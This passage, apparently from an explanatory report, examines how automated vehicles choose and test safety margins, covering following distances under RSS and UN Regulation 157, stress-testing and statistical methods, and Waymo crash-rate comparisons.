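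*SafeCast* (2025), a model that predicts the movements of traffic, uses a reaction time of 0.8 seconds on highways, which would raise the gap in the example to 93 metres. It estimates braking and acceleration limits from the recent motion of surrounding vehicles. This avoids excessive caution, but a car that has braked gently for the last minute may still be able to brake at 8 m/s².

### Too little margin

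Bocharov (2021), in a presentation on international vehicle rules, lists too little distance and speeding among the key contributors to road accidents. In the RSS example, a car follows another at 40 metres. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car brakes at only 4 m/s² after its half-second response, they collide at about 64 km/h. The self-play policy of Distelzweig and colleagues also caused more collisions without its penalty for short times to collision.

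Close driving can also affect people in ways that crash counts leave out. A pedestrian may be frightened because they do not know that the car's software has calculated a stopping point half a metre away, and a cyclist may swerve when a car passes too close.

### Too much margin

Other drivers are likely to move into a 79-metre gap on a motorway. Suppose a 5-metre car merges into the middle at the same speed, leaving 37 metres behind it. Under a literal reading of the single-lane rule, the car behind must brake at 4 m/s² for 1.3 seconds after its response time, which slows it from 30 to about 25 m/s. The next driver back then has to react to sudden braking for no visible reason. If the car instead restored the gap by driving 1 m/s slower, it would need about 40 seconds, during which someone else might merge.

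Long gaps also use up road space. If one car in ten keeps the 79-metre gap and each of the others passes a given point 1.5 seconds after the car ahead, the lane carries 8 per cent fewer vehicles at 30 metres per second than if every car followed at 1.5 seconds. Drivers who are more sensitive to risk likewise lower the maximum flow in a simulation in *Modelling Intra-driver Behavioral Adaptation through Risk Sensitivity and Regime Transitions* (2025).

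Slow acceleration has a similar effect. *SEIDM* (2026) examines the Intelligent Driver Model, a widely used formula for how cars follow each other. Even with more than 10 seconds to a possible collision, a car using the model typically accelerates at less than 0.25 m/s², so it takes more than 20 seconds to gain 5 m/s while the gap in front of it keeps growing.

At junctions, the time lost rises much faster than the margin. Suppose a car wants to turn across a stream of traffic and goes only when the next car is at least T seconds away. If cars arrive at random at a rate of q per second, the average wait is

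(e^(qT) − 1 − qT) / q

| Gap the car requires (seconds) | Average wait with 600 cars an hour (seconds) | Average wait with 1,200 cars an hour (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 7.9 |
| 7 | 6.3 | 21 |
| 9 | 12 | 48 |

Adding four seconds of margin lengthens the wait by 9 seconds in light traffic and 40 seconds in heavy traffic. Drivers stuck behind the car may then overtake it or take risks of their own. Similarly, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a car that changed lanes only when nobody else had to adjust at all would block traffic in most societies.

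Stopping can also be dangerous. Lambert (2026), in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, reports a fatal crash in Mesa, Arizona, in which another vehicle hit a stationary Model 3 from behind. The Model 3's driver assistance was on, and a nearly identical death had occurred in Florida weeks earlier. This does not prove that the software stopped the car. But a driver approaching at 30 m/s who reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 100 metres to stop, so a standstill in a motorway lane is rarely a safe state.

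### Distances in UN Regulation 157

The most specific international rules on following distance apply to automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself within its lane on motorway-type roads. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) permits this at up to 130 km/h and sets minimum following distances for speeds up to 60 km/h. The third column gives the RSS distance for two cars at the same speed, calculated with the values from the motorway example.

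| Speed (km/h) | Minimum for cars (metres) | RSS distance (metres) | Minimum for buses and lorries (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 30 | 10.8 | 11.0 | 15.0 |
| 50 | 20.8 | 22.8 | 30.6 |
| 60 | 26.7 | 30.2 | 40.0 |

The two sets of distances nearly agree, although the regulation uses a simple time gap that rises from 1.0 to 1.6 seconds for cars. It also requires the car to avoid a collision if the vehicle in front brakes as hard as it can, unless that vehicle has just cut in and shortened the gap.

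After another vehicle cuts in, the car must restore its following distance without harsh braking, except in an emergency. The regulation also requires manufacturers to address *string instability*, in which each car amplifies the speed changes of the one ahead. If every driver in a line brakes 10 per cent harder than the one ahead, the eleventh brakes 2.6 times as hard as the first.

The regulation calls for harder emergency braking than the RSS example does. If a vehicle cuts in while travelling 10 metres per second slower than the automated car, the automated car must avoid a crash if the gap is at least 11.8 metres and the sideways movement has been visible for 0.72 seconds. The calculation assumes braking at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 seconds.

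In a regular lane change, the automated car may not force a car approaching from behind to brake harder than 3 m/s², and the two must stay at least one second apart. If the automated car drives at 25 metres per second and the other approaches at 35, the gap at the start must be about 46 metres, whereas RSS with the example values would require 141 metres.

The limits are looser if the car has to change lanes to reach a safe stopping place. When it moves towards a slower lane or the hard shoulder, half a second between the cars is enough, and the lane change may make the approaching car brake at up to 3.7 m/s². In the same example, the required gap falls to 30 metres. The smaller margin is reasonable because staying in a fast lane with a fault is also dangerous.

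When the sensors detect no vehicle behind, the car must act as if one is just beyond their range, travelling at 160 km/h on a road with a 130 km/h limit. A car moving at 90 km/h therefore needs a rear sensor range of about 96 metres before it may change lanes.

### Rules above 60 km/h and for driverless cars

Above 60 km/h, Regulation 157 refers to the traffic law of each country, which is often vague. Austria, for example, requires drivers to leave enough room to stop if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. According to oesterreich.gv.at's *Safety distance*, a driver with a gap of 0.2 to 0.4 seconds risks a fine and a recorded offence, and one with less than 0.2 seconds loses the licence for at least six months. At 130 km/h, a gap of 0.4 seconds is 14 metres, a two-second gap is 72 metres, and the RSS distance with the example values is 109 metres. An operator can therefore choose from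 a wide range of gaps without risking these penalties.

In tunnels, a stricter European directive requires cars to stay two seconds behind the vehicle in front and heavy goods vehicles to keep twice that distance, according to CEDR, the association of European road directors.

Rules for fully driverless cars mostly don't specify a safety distance. The EU rules require "appropriate distances" but give no figure. In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules approved the first global regulations on automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must audit their safety management, monitor the cars in service and show that the system drives at least as well as a competent human. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft relies on a *safety case*, a structured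 argument backed by evidence, instead of one fixed performance threshold. Manufacturers can therefore choose their own margins but have to justify them.

The forum adopted the rules under two agreements. Countries in the first, from 1958, recognise each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the second, which has no such recognition, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The version for the first agreement, Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified that agreement's 62 members of the draft on 30 July, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them (at least 13) object.

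Regulators also have to decide how much disruption to accept. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes a British proposal to clarify the draft's ban on unreasonable disruption to traffic. Under the proposal, a car may join from a slip road, slow for a traffic light or wait at an unprotected turn, even if others have to adapt their speed. It allows both cautious waiting and assertive merging, but does not specify how long a car can wait before the delay becomes unreasonable.

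### Driving styles and recent investigations

Some carmakers let the driver choose the margin. In October 2025 Tesla offered several speed profiles in its supervised driving system, from "Sloth" to "Mad Max". Tesla described "Mad Max" in its release notes as faster and more inclined to change lanes than the next profile down, "Hurry". The driver's choice changes the risk to people outside the car, who have no say in it. In the RSS example, driving 10 per cent faster increases the minimum gap by 18 per cent, so a profile that raises the speed but keeps the same gap reduces the margin.

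The new UN rules do not cover assisted driving, so they do not apply to Tesla's supervised system. A separate UN regulation, number 171, applies to driver assistance in countries that have adopted it. In the text published by the European Union, responsibility remains with the driver, so a driver who selects an aggressive profile is still responsible for what the car does.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, chooses the safety margin for all its passengers. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Waymo's cars in San Francisco had become more assertive. A more assertive car can block traffic less and miss fewer gaps, but the number of complaints about hesitation does not indicate whether the remaining margin is large enough.

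In the United States, federal investigators have focused on broken traffic rules rather than following distances. On 9 October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.88 million Teslas. Some had run red lights or entered opposing lanes with the supervised system on, according to *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (新浪网, 2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Sina. A weighted objective is a poor way to enforce either rule, because it could let a planner run a red light to save a few seconds.

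A year later, the agency opened a case to decide whether to grant a petition for an investigation into Tesla's driverless taxis. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) covers about 1,000 vehicles and lists no crashes or injuries. The petitioner supplied three links to video footage.

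## Testing whether the margin is large enough

Teams that choose their own margins need evidence that those margins cover the errors a car makes. Simulation can test a plan against thousands of disturbances, and closed-track tests show whether the simulated errors resemble the real ones. Crash records cover situations that nobody thought to simulate.

### How to run a test campaign

1. Engineers define failure before the first run.
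2. They expose every plan to the same disturbances.
3. They increase the disturbances beyond the values used to size the margin, until the car fails.
4. They repeat some of the tests on a closed track.

The test starts with a definition of failure, because the result can depend more on that definition than on the plan. In the 2026 study by Gulisano and colleagues, the plan with no margin failed 16 of 1,000 runs if failure meant losing control, but 889 if it meant staying at the grip limit for more than 0.1 seconds. A team that chose its definition after seeing these results could call the plan nearly safe or nearly undrivable. When Gulisano and colleagues changed the threshold to 0.05 and 0.15 seconds, the counts changed but the plans with margins still did better, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single failure rate.

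Using the same disturbances for every plan makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose plan A fails 300 of 1,000 runs and plan B fails 280. With separate random disturbances, the gap of 2 percentage points is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. With identical disturbances, engineers can compare the plans run by run. If B failed only in runs where A also failed, the plans differ in 20 runs and B did better in all of them. If the plans were equally good, one of them would do better in all 20 about once in 500,000 tests.

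Increasing the disturbances shows the level at which each plan fails. The table gives the results for the 90-degree bend, with a car that does not slow down when it loses grip.

| Margin | Time added (seconds) | Loss of grip from the midpoint that the plan survives | Sideways position error that the plan survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 0 m |
| 5 per cent of grip | 0.10 | 5% | 0 m |
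| Half-metre strips | 0.11 | 3.3% | 0.5 m |

The grip margin and the strips add almost the same time, but a test that varied only grip or only position would favour the margin designed for that error. Delay needs a separate test. In the run to the wall, a plan that brakes at 7.6 m/s² instead of 8 still stops in time if the brakes engage up to 0.065 seconds late, provided the controller then brakes fully.

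On a closed track, engineers raise the acceleration limits in steps, as TUM did, and end a run if the car strays too far from its path. They then compare the logged errors with the simulated ones. If the real errors are larger, the engineers have to correct the simulator and repeat the campaign, because the earlier passes are no longer valid.

### What clean runs can prove

If each run fails with probability p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95 per cent confidence:

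p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It gives the limit of about 0.3 per cent for the 1,000 clean runs on the Barcelona sector, and those runs alone cannot support a stronger claim. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two failures raise it to 6.3/n. The rule assumes independent runs under the same conditions, so the count of runs starts again after any change to the plan, the software or the tyres.

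Road driving requires much lower rates. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) calculated how often human drivers crashed in four metropolitan areas, excluding motorways. The last column applies the rule of three to their figures.

| Event | Human rate per million miles | Miles without such an event needed to show a lower rate |
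|---|---|---|
| Any police-reported crash | 4.06 | 0.74 million |
| Crash with a non-fatal injury | 1.49 | 2.0 million |
| Fatal crash | 0.022 | 136 million |

Even a much safer car may need more than 136 million miles. A car with a fifth of the human rate of fatal crashes would have only a 55 per cent chance of driving that far without a fatal crash.

By comparison, 1,000 runs through the simulated Barcelona sector add up to about 330 kilometres. They can still help estimate safety on the road because every run contained a disturbance. If a comparable push hit a car once every 1,000 kilometres, and the car then lost control less than 0.3 per cent of the time, such pushes would cause fewer than one loss of control per 333,000 kilometres. Human drivers have a police-reported crash about once every 396,000 kilometres, so the simulated result would not yet be good enough. The calculation also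 depends on how often such pushes occur, which only data from real driving can show.

### Finding rare failures in simulation

Ordinary random simulation wastes most of its runs on uneventful driving. To estimate a failure probability p with a relative standard error ε, it needs about

n = 1 / (pε²)

runs. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) gives the example of an event with a probability of 0.001, which takes 10 million samples for a relative error of 1 per cent.

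*Importance sampling* makes the dangerous cases more common and then corrects for having done so. If f is the real probability density of a disturbance x and g is the density used in the simulation, the estimate is

p ≈ (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) f(xᵢ) / g(xᵢ)

where I is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) applies this to cars that cut in front of an automated vehicle, and uses a procedure called the cross-entropy method to choose g.

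Engineers can estimate how often a car crosses the track edge from far fewer simulated passes if they shift the simulated errors towards the edge. With a sideways error of 0.3 metres (one standard deviation) and a margin of 1.33 metres, a car crosses the edge on about one pass in 200,000. Ordinary simulation needs about 20 million passes to estimate that rate to within 10 per cent. If engineers instead centre the simulated errors on 1.33 metres, half the passes cross the edge. They correct for the shift by counting each crossing as a tiny fraction of a failure, about 0.00005 for a car that only just crosses. About 500 passes then give the same accuracy.

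The estimate is accurate only if f matches the real distribution of errors. If 1 per cent of passes have a standard deviation of 1.5 metres, as in the earlier example of rare large errors, the car crosses once in 530 passes. With the wrong f, importance sampling would still give one in 200,000, and the small statistical error would not reveal the mistake.

*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely failure instead of estimating how often failures occur. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as finding the most probable sequence of states and disturbances that ends in a failure, such as a collision. The search treats the simulated car as a black box and chooses disturbances at each step, while a learning algorithm guides the search towards likely failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applies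 the method to a car with noisy sensors approaching a pedestrian crossing.

In a simplified crossing problem that can be solved by hand, a car brakes from 20 m/s at 8 m/s² and plans to stop 2 metres before the crossing. Three independent, normally distributed errors can make it stop late.

| Error | Effect of one standard deviation (metres) | Share of the most likely 2-metre overrun (metres) |
|---|---|---|
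| Brakes 2 per cent weaker | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Brakes 0.02 seconds late | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| Wrong position estimate | 0.3 | 0.36 |

In the most likely failure, several errors combine and none exceeds two standard deviations. Weak brakes alone would cause a failure only if they were four standard deviations from normal, which is about 55 times less likely. A test that varied one error at a time would therefore miss the most likely failure.

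The search can also return useless answers. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that it tends to find failures no car could avoid and to repeat the same types. Engineers learn nothing about the margin from a collision with a pedestrian who steps out two metres ahead of a moving car. Corso and colleagues added knowledge about driving to the search, which then found a wider range of failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a variant that looks for failures in one system that do not occur in another, and demonstrates it on aircraft collision avoidance. The same idea would suit comparing two racing plans whose margins lie in different places.

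### What to log

A crash or a spin gives one data point. Five continuous measurements give engineers something to learn from on every run:

- **Smallest distance to each limit.** Engineers need this separately for each corner and each edge, because an average over the lap hides the corner with no room left.
- **Saturation ratio.** The log should include how long each axle stays near 1 as well as the peak, and the planned ratio at the same point.
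- **Steering effort.** In the simulations of Gulisano and colleagues, the worst tenth of runs on the plan with no margin needed more than twice the effort of typical runs on the plans with margins.
- **Time to collision.** Engineers should record the gap in seconds beside it. Two cars travelling at 30 metres per second with 5 metres between them have an infinite time to collision because the gap is not closing, yet the car behind has 0.17 seconds to react if the front car brakes.
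- **Use of the backup manoeuvre.** The log should include the time-to-react when it began and whether the danger was real.

Driven time is also worth reporting alongside planned time. In every case in the 1,000-run tests, the controller typically took longer than planned, but the gap shrank as the margin grew.

Counts of near misses reveal a change much sooner than crashes do. Take the 1.33-metre margin again and count every pass on which the car uses more than half of it. If the standard deviation of the sideways error rises from 0.3 to 0.4 metres, the counts over 100 laps with 20 contacts each change as follows:

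| | Expected count at 0.3 m | Expected count at 0.4 m |
|---|---|---|
| More than half the margin used | 27 | 96 |
| Edge crossed | 0.01 | 0.9 |

The number of near misses more than triples, though the car may well never have crossed the edge. The same reasoning applies to road testing. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that minor collisions are much more frequent than severe ones, so it takes fewer miles to estimate their rate. It considers 6.1 million miles with trained operators enough to detect moderate to large differences in the two mildest of its four severity classes.

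Near misses predict crashes only if both have the same causes. If 1 per cent of passes have the large 1.5-metre error, the expected near-miss count rises only from 27 to 33, which is within normal variation, but the car would cross the edge about 400 times as often. A sensor fault that occurs once in a thousand laps has no effect on the near-miss count until it first occurs.

The counts can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. A plan that drives at the grip limit saturates the axles by design. A filter that brakes early reduces the number of short gaps ahead but may surprise the driver behind. A wrong position estimate can keep an edge crossing out of the log.

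### What driverless fleets show

Waymo publishes the largest record of driverless mileage. By June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers on similar roads in the same areas, excluding motorways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault.

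| Crashes with a reported injury | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85) |
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | 96% (94–98) |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% (90–100) |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% (84–97) |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% (36–58) |

The intervals here are calculated from the crash counts, assuming the human rate is exact. That rate is an estimate, because Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of human injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the overall reduction would still be about 74 per cent. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, Waymo had 3 crashes, compared with an expected 58, a reduction of 95 per cent with an interval of 85 to 99 per cent.

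Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to judge fatal crashes separately. At the human rate found by Teoh and colleagues, about six fatal crashes would occur in 271.3 million miles, so only a count of zero or one would be clearly lower.

Independent research by Teoh and colleagues, on a smaller sample, also found lower crash rates for Waymo than for human drivers. They compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles. The researchers read each crash report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 0.32 times the human rate (95 per cent interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with a non-fatal injury, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt.

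The earlier peer-reviewed analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles. It found the same 96 per cent reduction in injury crashes at junctions, and no crash type in which Waymo did significantly worse than the human benchmarks.

Rear-end crashes are the most direct evidence about following distance. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead at 0.09 times the human rate (0.02 to 0.37), based on two crashes, so the gap they keep in front seems large enough for city driving. Other vehicles ran into Waymo cars from behind at 0.60 times the human rate (0.35 to 1.03), based on 13 crashes. That interval includes 1, so Waymo cars may be hit from behind as often as human-driven cars.

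*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) extended the comparison to all US operators by looking at the mix of crashes instead of the rate per mile. In rear-end crashes above a severity threshold, driverless cars were the striking vehicle 0.121 times as often as the struck one (0.05 to 0.23). For human drivers the ratio is 1.

Abrupt braking could produce the same pattern, because it makes a car more likely to be hit from behind. Jang doubts this explanation because driverless cars were stationary at impact in 52 per cent of rear-end crashes, against 65 per cent for human-driven cars. But a car that brakes sharply may be hit while it is still moving, so this comparison does not settle the question. A smaller reduction in being struck would also be normal for a careful car, which can do little about an inattentive driver behind it.

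Crash rates cannot isolate the effect of a safety margin, because they also reflect better attention, obedience to speed limits and the ability to see in all directions. They pool results from years of different software. City driving rarely approaches the grip limit, so a low crash rate there does not show how a car would behave at the limit on a wet bend.

Even a large fleet takes a long time to detect a change in its crash rate. Waymo has about 0.32 front-to-rear injury crashes per million miles. To reliably detect a 20 per cent rise after a software update, it would need roughly 1.3 billion miles before the update and as many after it. A company that shortens its following distances therefore has to rely on near-miss data and simulation until it has driven enough miles to confirm the choice from crash rates.

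### Signs of a wrong margin

No single measurement settles whether a margin is right, but some patterns in the logs point to a particular fault.

| Pattern | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The largest deviations use up most of the margin, and the near-miss count rises with speed | Too small |
| The controller needs repeated steering corrections and never matches the planned time | Too small |
| The backup manoeuvre starts in ordinary driving, and the danger is real | Too small |
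| A driver or controller regularly beats the planned time without nearing a limit | Too large |
| The planner often finds no valid plan, or the car waits while others go | Too large |
| Other cars keep moving into the gap ahead | Too large for the traffic |
| The car uses all its margin in two corners and almost none elsewhere | In the wrong place |
| The car always runs on the same side of its line | In the wrong place; correct the offset first |
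| The car leaves the road with its tyres saturated, despite wide strips at the edges | Too little grip in reserve |
| The car crosses the edge with grip to spare | Too little road in reserve, or a wrong position estimate |
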